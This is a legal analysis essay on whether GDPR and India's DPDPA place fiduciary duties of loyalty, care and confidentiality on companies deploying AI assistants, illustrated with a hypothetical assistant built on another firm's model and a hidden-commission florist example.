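# Data protection fiduciary duties as a means of regulating AI deployers

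## Who owes data protection duties when an AI system is used

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. Its best-known statute is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. India's parliament passed a counterpart in August 2023, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (DPDPA) (Government of India, 2023). Both statutes put most of their duties on whoever decides why and how to use the information. That party is called the "controller" in the GDPR and the "data fiduciary" in the DPDPA, a term from the law on trustees and others who must act loyally for people who depend on them.

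Neither statute mentions artificial intelligence, but both cover AI companies, because products that converse with people or process their files are constantly handling information about them. It is unclear whether duties about personal data can constrain a company that deploys a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) or whether they affect little beyond its record-keeping. A "deployer" here is any organisation that puts an AI model to use, for others or for itself, whether or not it built the model. Several companies are usually involved in one AI product, so the first step is to determine which of them owes the duties, and to whom.

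### The basic terms

Article 4 of the GDPR, which Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces in *CHAPTER I*, defines the regulation's terms. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. A person can be identified indirectly, for instance through location data or an online identifier. Processing is any operation on such data, including collection, storage, consultation, use and erasure, so an assistant that opens an email to summarise it is processing personal data even if it keeps nothing afterwards.

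A controller is the person, company or public body that "alone or jointly with others" determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If an employer uses a payroll company to pay its staff, the employer is the controller and the payroll company is its processor.

These roles attach to a particular use of data, so one company can hold different roles for different uses. The roles determine who is responsible for compliance, according to *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (final version 2021) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Companies cannot simply pick the role they prefer. France's regulator, the CNIL, adopted guidance in June 2025 that bases the roles on who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract calls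 the parties (Digital Policy Alert, *National Commission on Informatics and Liberty adopted guidance*).

The Indian terms correspond closely to the European ones. The data fiduciary determines "the purpose and means" of processing, alone or with others, and the data processor works on its behalf. The data subject is called the "data principal", a term that also includes the parents of anyone under eighteen. The DPDPA covers only digital data, including digitised paper records. Both laws exempt individuals who handle other people's data for private or household purposes.

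### The two laws in outline

Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal ground for every use of personal data. One ground is consent, and another is "legitimate interests", which permits processing without consent when people's rights do not outweigh a real interest. Data subjects can demand that the controller give them access to their data, correct it or erase it. The controller must take measures that fit the risk and be able to demonstrate compliance. It must also assess high-risk processing before it starts and must normally report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. The law also binds companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

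The DPDPA is shorter and relies more on consent. A data fiduciary needs either consent or one of a closed list of "certain legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies, employment and state benefits. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the list has no equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis. The fiduciary must keep data secure, report breaches, erase data that have served their purpose and answer grievances, and the government can designate some companies as Significant Data Fiduciaries with further duties. Fines can reach 250 crore rupees, about $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* explains that the Act has a narrower reach abroad than the GDPR, because it covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India but not those that only profile them from abroad.

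India's main duties are not yet in force. The Act takes effect in three stages, the first of which began on 13 November 2025 with the definitions and the provisions that set up the regulator. Registration of "consent managers", platforms through which people can give and withdraw consent, opened a year later, according to *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026). Sections 3 to 17, which contain nearly all the provisions that bind a data fiduciary, take effect eighteen months after the first stage, in May 2027. The Takshashila Institution (2026) reported that in January 2026 the responsible ministry proposed bringing some provisions forward, including the rules on transfers abroad. The general deadline was still in place in September, when India's largest bank was preparing for it, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026).

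### "Provider" and "deployer" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also defines roles, but they do not match those in the GDPR. Under *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool and runs it on applicants is a deployer, and the company that sells the tool is the provider. This definition of "deployer" is narrower than the one given above, which would cover a company offering a chatbot to the public. The term "AI Act deployer" refers to the narrower sense.

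A company can have a role under both the AI Act and the GDPR, because the AI Act assigns roles by what a company does with a product and the GDPR by who makes the decisions about data. The CNIL's *Introduction to the self-assessment guide for AI systems* accepts that providers and professional users of AI can each be controllers, processors or both, and leaves the classification to case-by-case analysis. For example, a laboratory that trains a model on personal data it has chosen and then sells access to the model is both a GDPR controller for the training and an AI Act provider.

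### An assistant built on another company's model

Suppose firm A sells consumers an AI personal assistant. A has no model of its own, so it pays firm B for access to B's frontier model over the internet. A customer connects her email account and payment card so the assistant can read her messages, send new ones in her name and buy things. She tells it to move Friday's dinner with a friend and send him flowers.

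A's software fetches the friend's recent emails, adds them to the request and sends both to B. The model returns a draft message and an order. A's software sends the message and gives the friend's address to a florist. Freshfields, a law firm, describes the same pattern in offices, where one instruction can set off a chain of calendar lookups, queries and outgoing messages, all involving personal data, with no human decision at any step.

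*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, is the official guidance closest to this case. It covers organisations that use AI agents in their own work and expressly excludes domestic use and model development, so applying it to A takes some extrapolation, but its method still applies. The AEPD determines each outside company's role by starting from the role it would have had if people had done the job without an agent, then taking into account any extra processing the agent introduces. A website that supplies opening hours, and cannot tell who wants them, has no data protection role. A service that receives personal data to carry out part of the task is a processor. A business that receives the data for its own dealings can be a separate controller.

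A is the controller for data about its customers because it designed the product, chose the model and decided what the assistant may read and how long to keep it. B, which runs the model on A's behalf, is A's processor. Article 28 of the European Union regulation requires a contract under which B must follow A's documented instructions, help with data subjects' requests, submit to audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. B needs A's authorisation to bring in another processor, such as a cloud host. The florist is a controller for its own sales records.

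Regulators have kept to this arrangement even though the assistant's model picks which emails to open and so arguably has a hand in the "means". According to Inside Privacy's summary, the AEPD treats an agent as a technical means with no legal standing of its own. The UK regulator, the ICO, likewise holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, though it acknowledges that agents bring new difficulties, including sorting controllers from processors along the supply chain. The AEPD is also concerned that an agent with a user's credentials could give consents or enter contracts in her name, tying her to new controllers she never chose.

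The friend is the harder case because he has no dealings with A or B and may not know that either exists. His emails are still personal data about him, so he is a data subject like any customer. The household exemption probably covers the customer, who is arranging a dinner. It does not cover A, because the exemption is for natural persons and, under recital 18, the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for private processing.

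A is most likely the controller for the friend's data too, though it could still argue that it only runs errands for the customer and is her processor. That argument looks weak under the CNIL's *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, which identifies a controller by its decisions about the "essential means" of processing, including the type of data, the length of the processing, the recipients and the categories of people concerned. A makes most of those decisions when it designs the product, while the customer only connects an account and types a request.

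If an employer bought the assistant for its staff and connected their work mailboxes, the employer would become the controller, A would be its processor, and B would be a processor engaged by A.

The roles are the same under India's DPDPA, with A as data fiduciary and B as data processor, but the friend has fewer rights. The Act gives rights of access, correction and erasure only to people who consented to the processing or volunteered their data to the fiduciary, and the friend did neither. He could bring a grievance about how A handles his data, and later complain to the regulator, but he could not require A to tell him what data it holds.

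Training needs a separate analysis. B selected the data and trained its model before A was involved, so A has no role in the training. The CNIL considers that a provider which starts such a project and assembles the dataset on its own account may be a controller.

The position is different if B wants to train its next model on the emails that pass through A's assistant. The AEPD gives retraining as an example of a use unrelated to the original controller's purposes. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by setting its own purposes counts as a controller for that processing and is fully responsible for it. If A's contract permits the training, A has passed the data to another controller and needs a justification for doing so. If A and B plan the training together, they are joint controllers, and the friend may exercise his rights against either of them, however they have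 split the work. B stays a processor only where it trains on A's instructions and for A's purposes, for example when A orders a version of the model tuned for A's assistant.

### When the model maker sells the assistant itself

If B launches the same assistant under its own name, B becomes the controller for the customer's data, the friend's data and any training on either. A complaint is then simpler to address because only one company made the decisions.

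Removing A also removes a safeguard, however. A's own liability gave it a reason to audit B and to refuse B the emails for training, and A had a contract it could enforce. Without A, running the assistant and training on what it reads are still two purposes that each need their own legal ground, but only B is in a position to keep them apart day to day, and B would gain from blurring them.

Roles under the AI Act also change between the two versions. In the two-company version, A is the provider of the assistant and B is the provider of the model inside it. When B sells directly, it is the provider of both. The customer is not a deployer under the Act in either version, because her use is private. The example may contain no deployer under the Act, unless running the service counts as "using" it. That possibility is one reason to keep the wider meaning of "deployer".

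### Processors under Indian law

Processors have far fewer duties in India than in Europe. The GDPR binds B directly even when B only follows A's instructions. B must keep records of its processing, secure the data, cooperate with regulators, alert A to a breach without undue delay, and tell A at once if an instruction appears unlawful. The DPDPA places almost no such duties on processors. Section 8 makes the data fiduciary responsible for whatever a processor does on its behalf, "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary". The fiduciary must have a "valid contract" with the processor, though the Act does not prescribe its contents, and must make the processor erase data when erasure is due. If B's poor security exposes the emails, A is liable and can try to recover the money from B under the contract, as India's National e-Governance Division explains in *The Digital Personal Data Protection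 Act, 2023*.

The position of processors is not entirely settled. According to a legal note published by Chambers and Partners, one of the 2025 rules obliges processors, as well as fiduciaries, to retain data for at least a year. *Top 10 operational impacts of India's DPDPA* (2023), published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, notes that the penalty clause refers to a breach by a "person" rather than by a data fiduciary, which leaves some doubt about whether processors are safe from fines. The doubt seems small, because a fine requires a breach and processors have hardly any duties under the Act that they could breach.

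The line between the two roles therefore matters more in India. If B sold the assistant directly, it would go from almost no statutory duties to the full set. The IAPP reads the definition of a data fiduciary as including a processor that sets its own purposes, so B would also take on the full set, for the training alone, if it used A's data to train its own model. The Act has no rules on how joint fiduciaries share responsibility, and the IAPP expects disputes over blame between a fiduciary and its processor to end up in court or arbitration. It advises fiduciaries to insist on indemnities and periodic audits, which A may struggle to get if it is a small firm and B is a large model maker.

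Under section 17(3), the government may also exempt chosen data fiduciaries, including startups, from the duties to give notice, keep data accurate, erase data and grant access. If A received that exemption, nobody would owe its customers those duties for the assistant's ordinary operation, because B, as a processor, does not owe them.

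## What a fiduciary duty is and whether data protection law imposes one

India's term for a controller, "data fiduciary", suggests much more than secure storage and a clear privacy notice. In ordinary legal usage, a fiduciary must put another person's interests ahead of its own. If firm A owed that duty to the customer who uses its personal assistant, the law would directly constrain what the assistant does for her. Whether A owes it depends on what makes someone a fiduciary and on whether the GDPR or the DPDPA imposes the duty, regardless of what either law calls controllers.

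### Loyalty, care and confidentiality

Fiduciary duties apply to people who do a job for someone else from a position of greater expertise or power. Doctors, lawyers, trustees and company directors are the usual examples. As *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, the duties go beyond the terms of a contract, so a patient does not have to negotiate for them.

The duty of confidentiality stops a doctor from telling a patient's employer about the patient's depression. The duty of care requires reasonable skill, and a lawyer who forgets the deadline for an appeal breaches it even if he meant well. The duty of loyalty forbids serving oneself at the client's expense. A doctor breaches it if she refers patients to a clinic because she owns a share of it, and so does a lawyer who learns from a client that some land is about to rise in value and buys it himself. Under the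 traditional rule, the lawyer must hand over a secret profit even if the client lost nothing by it, although the client's informed consent can release him.

The strictness of a fiduciary duty varies with the relationship. *Fiduciary relationships as a means to protect privacy* (Bailey and Goyal, 2020) compares trust law and company law in India. A trustee who wants to buy the beneficiary's interest needs a court to find the deal "manifestly to the advantage" of the beneficiary. Company law generally relies on directors to disclose enough for shareholders to protect themselves.

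### Proposals to extend the duties to online companies

The best-known proposal is Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, observed that clients entrust professionals with information as well as money. A professional who holds such information is an "information fiduciary" and may not use it against the client. An online company normally has no such duty unless it accepts one in its terms of service, which it can rewrite. Balkin wanted legislatures or courts to impose the duty on companies that people trust to a similar degree, whatever the companies' size.

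In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) addressed a problem specific to the US, where companies can argue that collecting and selling data is speech protected by the First Amendment. Yet a lawyer has no general First Amendment right to reveal a client's secrets, even where a stranger who learned them might. If online companies resemble lawyers in the relevant way, the state can regulate what they do with their users' data. Balkin argued that they do, because the companies keep their operations secret, they encourage people to trust them, and their users cannot monitor what happens to the data.

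In *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, Balkin (2018) proposed that online companies' central obligation should be not to behave like con artists, who win people's trust to get information and then work against them. He did not want these companies to owe everything a doctor owes. He accepted that many online services make their money from personal data, and that people do not expect a search engine to look out for their health. He applied the obligation to home assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. People who talk to Alexa are talking to a corporation that may know intimate details of their lives, and Balkin thought that corporation should be an information fiduciary.

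Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American privacy scholars, ask for more in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). They are concerned about companies that use what they know about people to sort, nudge and manipulate them. They distinguish two kinds of loyalty in American law. Loyalty to a client who can give an expert clear instructions means obedience, so a lawyer must ultimately follow the client's wishes even when they look like mistakes. Loyalty to someone more vulnerable means acting in that person's best interests, so a trustee can refuse to let a teenage orphan spend the trust's money on sports cars.

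Richards and Hartzog choose the best-interests version for digital consumers, who are mostly unsophisticated and face far more powerful companies. This duty would forbid a company to design tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trusted it, to the extent that they have exposed themselves. It would arise when a company invites a person's trust and controls her data and online experience, and she makes herself vulnerable expecting that the company will not harm her. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) proposes adding specific rules for five activities, including personalisation and "influencing". *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2024) acknowledges that the content of the general duty is still unsettled.

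Loyalty can mean obeying a person's instructions or serving her best interests. It is hard to say which kind suits an AI assistant, because its user constantly gives it instructions, some more specific than others. If she names a florist, obedience seems right. But if she asks only for flowers, the software picks the florist, and her instruction does not settle whose interests that choice should serve.

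### The argument in four premises

These proposals suggest an argument for using data protection law to govern AI deployers:

1. People who use an AI system depend on a deployer that knows far more than they do.
2. Dependence of this kind gives rise to fiduciary duties.
3. Data protection statutes impose those duties, or courts and regulators can read them that way.
4. The duties govern how the system acts toward the user.

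If all four are true, a deployer whose assistant works against a customer is breaking data protection law. The fourth depends on how authorities apply particular provisions to a model's outputs and actions, so it remains open for now. The scholarly debate and the wording of the statutes are enough to test the other three.

### How far users depend on deployers

The first premise fits A's customer well. A's software can read her mailbox and spend her money. She cannot see the instructions A has given the model, how B trained it, or what A earns from an order. She could compare florists herself, but she pays for the assistant to do it for her.

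Lina Khan and David Pozen, the leading critics of Balkin's proposal, doubt that users depend on Facebook in this way. In *Symposium*, their introduction to an online debate, they note that Facebook gives people access to a communications network and does not exercise professional judgment for them. They add that Facebook does not need large amounts of personal data to provide this access, but takes the data in exchange for it. Both points are much weaker against an AI assistant, which makes individual judgments about its user's affairs and cannot rearrange a dinner without reading the emails about it. The analogy with a lawyer therefore fits an AI assistant better than it fits Facebook, the case that started the debate.

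Other deployments involve little dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot to convert a recipe from ounces to grams can check the answer. A bank that licenses a model for its own staff has lawyers and engineers and can bargain over audit rights.

Many people affected by an AI system are not its users. The friend whose emails A's assistant reads, for example, never placed any trust in A. Balkin accepts that this limits the fiduciary theory. He describes a loan or job applicant as dealing with a relative stranger, and he justifies regulating the automated decision with a different idea, "algorithmic nuisance". He compares the problem to pollution because companies that judge large numbers of people at little expense impose the resulting social harms on them. Data protection law covers both the friend and the loan applicant, so a fiduciary theory can justify only part of what the statutes already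 do.

### Whether dependence creates a duty

The second premise is mostly false as a description of existing law. Courts have recognised some duties toward people whose data a company holds, but not a duty of loyalty. *Information Fiduciaries and the Duty to Care for Data* (2021) discusses a Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruling that organisations collecting personal data owe a duty of reasonable care. A company can meet that standard by keeping the data secure and still use the data for its own ends. When Harold Feld considered the question in the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, no court had found an "information fiduciary" at common law. Feld thought Balkin's idea was valuable as a model for legislation.

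Indian courts also apply a strict test. Bailey and Goyal report that these courts require a marked imbalance of power, and have held that banks are not fiduciaries of their clients and that examining bodies are not fiduciaries of their students. In a few cases, the courts have treated only part of a relationship as fiduciary. A's customer could use those cases to argue that A is her fiduciary, but only for the information she handed over.

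The premise is more plausible as a claim about what legislatures should do, which is the version Khan and Pozen (2019) attack in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. One objection is that company directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, so a second set of duties, to users, would divide their loyalties. What is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its shareholders, because advertisers provide the revenue. Khan and Pozen expect shareholders to come first under the law of Delaware, where most of these companies are incorporated. They conclude that a government would have to either change corporate law or accept duties to users that are too weak to threaten profits.

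They also think the duties would address few of the harms. They attribute most of the damage to Facebook's market dominance and its advertising business, and a company can keep both while looking after data more loyally. They also worry that legislators who have declared a company a trusted caretaker may feel they have dealt with it and lose interest in structural reforms, such as separating its lines of business.

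In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, responds that directors' duties to the company would not conflict with a duty of loyalty to users, because Delaware law requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If a statute obliged a company to be loyal to its users, directors who knowingly ignored it would breach their duties to the company, even if ignoring it was profitable. Financial firms already owe loyalty to customers while having shareholders of their own. BlackRock, a Delaware company, managed $8.68 trillion for customers at the end of 2020, and Tuch knows of no court or regulator that has found the supposed conflict there.

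Tuch seems right about this, since companies already comply with many laws that reduce their profits, and a loyalty statute would be another. He also argues persuasively that a strong temptation to exploit people is a reason to impose a fiduciary duty, not an obstacle to one. But his reply works only if the duty is definite enough for directors to know when the company is breaching it. If the duty is vague, directors can settle doubtful cases in the shareholders' favour. Tuch concedes that supporters of the idea need to be more specific, and that a strict version could force companies to give up some sources of income.

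His reply is a weaker answer to the objection that the duties would cure few harms. Suppose B supplies the model behind most assistants on the market. Even if every firm in A's position were perfectly loyal to its users, B would keep its power over those firms. This matters less to someone whose aim is to stop assistants from steering their users. That person can accept a remedy that leaves market structure alone, provided it does not crowd out the reforms that Khan and Pozen favour. Khan and Pozen fear that it would, but this is a political prediction that is hard to test while no such law exists.

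Daniel Solove, whose work on fiduciary duties for data predates Balkin's, complains on his TeachPrivacy blog that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally". He wanted to adapt concepts from fiduciary law without importing all of its rules. Most legislators have tried to do roughly the same, so the word "fiduciary" is a poor guide to what a given law requires.

### American loyalty bills

The Data Care Act, which more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced in December 2018, came closest to enacting Balkin's proposal. It would have given online service providers duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. The loyalty clause would have barred a provider from using identifying data to benefit itself at a user's expense, but only where the use would cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. Plenty of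 self-serving conduct meets neither condition. The text of the New York Privacy Act of 2019 went further. It treated companies as fiduciaries and required them to put users' interests ahead of their own.

Neither became law. The Data Care Act lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2019, 2021 and 2023 without getting it to a floor vote. The New York bill lapsed with its legislative session. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act got further in 2022, when a House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Its first title was headed "Duty of Loyalty", though much of it was ordinary data protection, such as limits on collecting more data than a service needs.

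Academic interest has outlasted the bills. Serwin, Richards and colleagues begin *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* by observing that questions once confined to privacy law now arise in most fields of law.

### Fairness under the GDPR

The GDPR does not use the word "fiduciary". It does impose duties similar to those of care and confidentiality, because controllers must keep data secure and prevent unauthorised access. The provision closest to a duty of loyalty is the first principle in Article 5, which requires controllers to process data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner".

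The regulation does not define "fairly". The EDPB interprets it as ruling out processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading, and tells controllers not to exploit people's vulnerabilities. This largely overlaps with Balkin's rule about con artists. A company that collects someone's data for a stated purpose and then uses it against them is treating them unfairly on almost any reading of the word.

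The GDPR requires controllers to process personal data "fairly", but its structure makes it difficult to read a fiduciary's stricter duty of loyalty into that word. The regulation assumes that controllers have interests of their own and limits how they pursue them. Its "legitimate interests" ground lets a controller weigh its own benefit against the data subject's rights, which a fiduciary may not do. A lawyer who wants to profit from a client's secret, for example, cannot argue that his interest in the money outweighs the client's interest in the secret.

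Fairness also protects people on opposite sides of a dispute. Suppose A's customer tells her assistant to go through her landlord's emails and draft a demand for the return of her deposit. The landlord, like the friend, is a data subject, so A must treat him fairly too. A can do that by keeping his data secure and not misusing them, but it cannot act in the best interests of both him and his tenant. A duty that A owes to every data subject therefore has to be weaker than loyalty.

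The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 imposes a stronger duty on some data intermediaries than the GDPR imposes on controllers. Data intermediaries are services that connect people who have data with organisations that want to use it, and *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* classes them as fiduciaries. Article 12 of the Act requires an intermediary that helps people exercise their data rights to act in those people's best interest. The GDPR contains no such clause for controllers.

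### How "fiduciary" entered Indian law

India's term "data fiduciary" comes from a committee of experts under a retired Supreme Court judge, B. N. Srikrishna, which submitted a report and a draft bill in July 2018. The committee wanted to balance individuals' interests in their data against the interests of companies that use that data. It concluded that the law must view the relationship between the two as fiduciary because it rests on a basic presumption of trust, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*. *Data principal and data fiduciary in the Personal Data Protection Bill*, by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, explains that people expect an organisation to use their data fairly, whatever the contract says.

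The committee therefore renamed the data subject and the controller. It did not adopt a rival idea, recommended by India's telecoms regulator, that individuals should own their personal data. According to The Wire's *Why the Srikrishna Committee Rejected Ownership of Data*, several critics thought the draft gave citizens less than they deserved by leaving out ownership.

The 2018 draft did attach a duty to the new name. Anyone processing personal data owed the data principal fair and reasonable processing that respected her privacy. BloombergQuint's *Key Recommendations of Srikrishna Panel Report on Data Protection* listed fair and reasonable processing among the obligations of all data fiduciaries.

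Bailey and Goyal found that many duties in the revised 2019 bill resembled in kind those of doctors, trustees and directors, but that the standard of loyalty was low. The committee's report had repeatedly referred to users' "best interests", yet the bill used the phrase only once, about children. In general, a company had to act in good faith and make its processing predictable, which it could do even if the processing did the user no good. The bill defined "data fiduciary" without including the duties that Indian law places on other fiduciaries, so Bailey and Goyal judged the term "largely meaningless from a purely legal perspective". They thought it might still send a signal to courts, businesses and the public. They also speculated that the term made the bill easier to win support for, by suggesting more protection than the text contained.

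The government withdrew that bill in 2022. The much shorter DPDPA, which parliament passed the following year, kept the term "data fiduciary" but dropped the duty of fair and reasonable processing. Section 4 requires only a lawful purpose and either consent or a listed legitimate use, and it defines a lawful purpose as any purpose "not expressly forbidden by law". The Act gives children some special protection but has no general rule against processing that harms the data principal's interests. Bailey and Goyal's criticism of the 2019 bill therefore applies with more force to the Act.

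Parts of the Act do limit self-serving behaviour. Consent covers only the data necessary for the purpose stated in the notice. In one of the Act's examples, a user agrees to a telemedicine app's request for her phone contacts, but her consent does not cover them because the app does not need them to provide telemedicine. A company also cannot make users sign away their right to complain to the regulator. These rules would stop A from collecting data the assistant does not need, but they do not specify whose interests A must serve when it uses the data the assistant does need.

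Parliament chose to leave out even the weaker duty of fairness, which counts heavily against giving the word "fiduciary" its ordinary meaning in the Act. A court could still try to do so, relying on the committee's reasoning or on the cases that treat part of a relationship as fiduciary, though the Act's procedure would make this harder. Judges developed fiduciary law by deciding disputes between beneficiaries and fiduciaries, but the DPDPA sends complaints to an administrative board and bars civil courts from hearing matters the board can decide. Penalties under the Act also go to the state, whereas a disloyal trustee must give his profit to the beneficiary.

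The DPDPA creates one genuine fiduciary, the consent manager, which must act on the data principal's behalf and is accountable to her. The 2025 rules require it to act in a fiduciary capacity and to avoid conflicts of interest with data fiduciaries. The rule on conflicts would be unnecessary if data fiduciaries already owed data principals a duty of loyalty.

On the third premise, both statutes impose duties of care and confidentiality, but neither imposes a general duty of loyalty. The statute that uses the term "fiduciary" is weaker than the GDPR, which also imposes a duty of fairness that prohibits deception and the worst exploitation.

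### A shop that pays to be recommended

Suppose A's customer asks for flowers for her friend and does not name a florist. Two nearby shops sell similar bouquets, one for $50 and the other for $60. The more expensive shop pays A a commission of $9 per order, and A has set its assistant to prefer shops that pay commissions. The assistant buys the $60 bouquet and tells the customer that it has found a good local florist.

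Under the traditional rule for fiduciaries, this is a clear breach. A took a secret profit from a decision it made for someone else, and it would owe her the $9 even if the shop had been the cheaper one. A could avoid liability by telling her about the commission and getting her informed consent.

The result varies more under the newer proposals for online companies. Richards and Hartzog's duty would probably forbid the arrangement, because A has built a conflict with the customer's interests into the product. Disclosing it in the terms of service should not make it acceptable, since they reject the idea that notices nobody reads can justify exploiting people. Balkin accepts that online companies make money from their users' data, so his version would presumably allow a clearly labelled sponsored suggestion, but a hidden commission on a worse deal looks like the con artist's betrayal of trust.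 The Data Care Act might have allowed even the hidden commission. An extra $10 is hardly a material financial harm, so to prohibit the practice a court would have had to find it highly offensive to a reasonable user.

Under the GDPR, the outcome depends on what A does with personal data. A needs the friend's address to deliver the flowers, and taking a commission on the order does not make that use of the address unfair. But it would be unfair under Article 5 for A to search the customer's emails for signs that she feels guilty about moving the dinner and will therefore overpay, because this exploits a vulnerability for a purpose she would not expect. A would also need a legal ground for that processing. If the assistant's suggestions count as direct marketing, the customer has an absolute right under Article 21 to stop A from using her data for them. The GDPR would barely restrict A from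 ranking florists purely by commission, however, if A used no information about the customer beyond her delivery area.

The DPDPA gives A still more freedom. Her consent would not cover searching her emails for signs of guilt, because that is not necessary for ordering flowers. But earning a commission is not a purpose that the Act forbids. In one of the Act's own examples, a woman messages an estate agent for help in finding a flat to rent. The agent may use her data to find one and must stop when she no longer wants help. The example does not address whether a landlord may pay the agent to recommend a particular flat. Any duty to disclose such a payment would have to come from agency or consumer law.

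Since 2022, EU consumer law has banned traders from providing search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher ranking. The ban is written for cases where a consumer has searched and received results, so it is less clear whether it covers an assistant that compares the shops itself and shows the customer only the order it has placed.

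## When a model, a prompt or an answer counts as personal data

The GDPR mostly doesn't cover A's hidden commission because A can rank florists without using information about its customer. Both statutes have this gap because their duties apply to a company only when it processes personal data. Personal data might appear in an AI product's training data, in the trained model, in the prompts and accounts the product reads, or in its answers. Regulators largely agree about all of these except the trained model.

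### Information about an identifiable person

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how to determine whether information relates to a person and whether that person is identifiable, both of which the GDPR's definition of personal data requires. The guidelines are still a draft, and the board took comments on them until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

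Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record is about the patient. The value of a house becomes information about its owner when a tax office uses it to calculate her bill. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes relates to the drivers if it also shows when they take breaks. A link through effect requires a concrete possibility that the processing will lead someone to treat the person differently from others.

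Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which does not require a name. If only one man on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies him.

Whether a person is identifiable can depend on who holds the data. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without having told the commenters. Several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions.

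According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a comment that expresses someone's opinion necessarily relates to its author. But coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because a recipient without the key may have no realistic way to identify anyone. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell the commenters that it might share their comments with Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew who had written them.

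The same dataset can be personal data for one company and anonymous for another, as the law firm Sidley notes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has proposed adding a version of this rule to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. India's DPDPA defines personal data as data about an individual "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data", but does not specify who must be able to identify them.

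### Training data

Developers gather much of their training text by web scraping, which means using software to copy web pages in bulk. The pages contain names, photographs and contact details, and the GDPR has no general exemption for data that are already public. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, confirm that the regulation applies when a developer extracts, cleans and stores such data. The developer must comply even if it does not know whose data it has collected. Its separate need for a legal basis to use the data usually depends on the "legitimate interests" ground.

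*EDPS v SRB* may help developers that obtain data from another company. Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* suggests that some coded datasets could fall outside the GDPR for a recipient that cannot re-identify anyone. This argument is stronger for a table of test results than for a mailbox, because an email with the names removed may still mention the writer's employer, home town and recent divorce. The EDPB adds that if a company is likely to pass data on to someone who could identify the people in them, the data are personal for that company too. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper, so a dataset that is anonymous today may not stay anonymous.

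### Public data and research in India

The DPDPA does not cover much of this material. Section 3(c)(ii) excludes personal data that the data principal has made public or caused someone to make public, and data that someone else has published because Indian law required it, as with an electoral roll. In the Act's illustration, a woman reveals personal data on social media while blogging her views, and the Act does not apply to those data.

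It is less clear how far this exclusion covers scraping. On a broad reading, a developer may copy the open web and train on it without consent. The wording supports that reading in one respect, because the exclusion applies regardless of purpose. Once the woman has published her data, it makes no difference under the Act whether a company uses them to train a chatbot or to build a profile of her.

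On a narrow reading, the exclusion helps scrapers much less, because it depends on who published the data. A newspaper report about the woman, a friend's photograph of her and a leaked customer list are all public, but she published none of them. If she writes about her own illness and her sister's in the same post, the exclusion covers only the information about her own. A scraper collecting billions of pages cannot reliably make these distinctions.

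The narrow reading fits the text better, since parliament could have excluded all public data but instead specified who must have published them. It leaves some questions open, such as whether data remain excluded after the person deletes her post. No court has had to answer them, because the section is not yet in force.

A developer might also rely on section 17(2)(b), which exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics. The exemption applies only if nobody uses the data to make a decision specific to a data principal, and the processing must meet standards in the 2025 rules, such as using no more data than necessary and keeping the data secure. The Act does not define research or limit the exemption to universities. B could therefore argue that training a general-purpose model is research and involves no decision about any particular person whose posts it uses.

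That argument is plausible for an experimental model and weaker for a product that B intends to sell. It would not cover running A's assistant, which is a commercial service. A bank that trained a model on its borrowers' records would also lose the exemption if it used those records to decide whether to lend to the same borrowers again.

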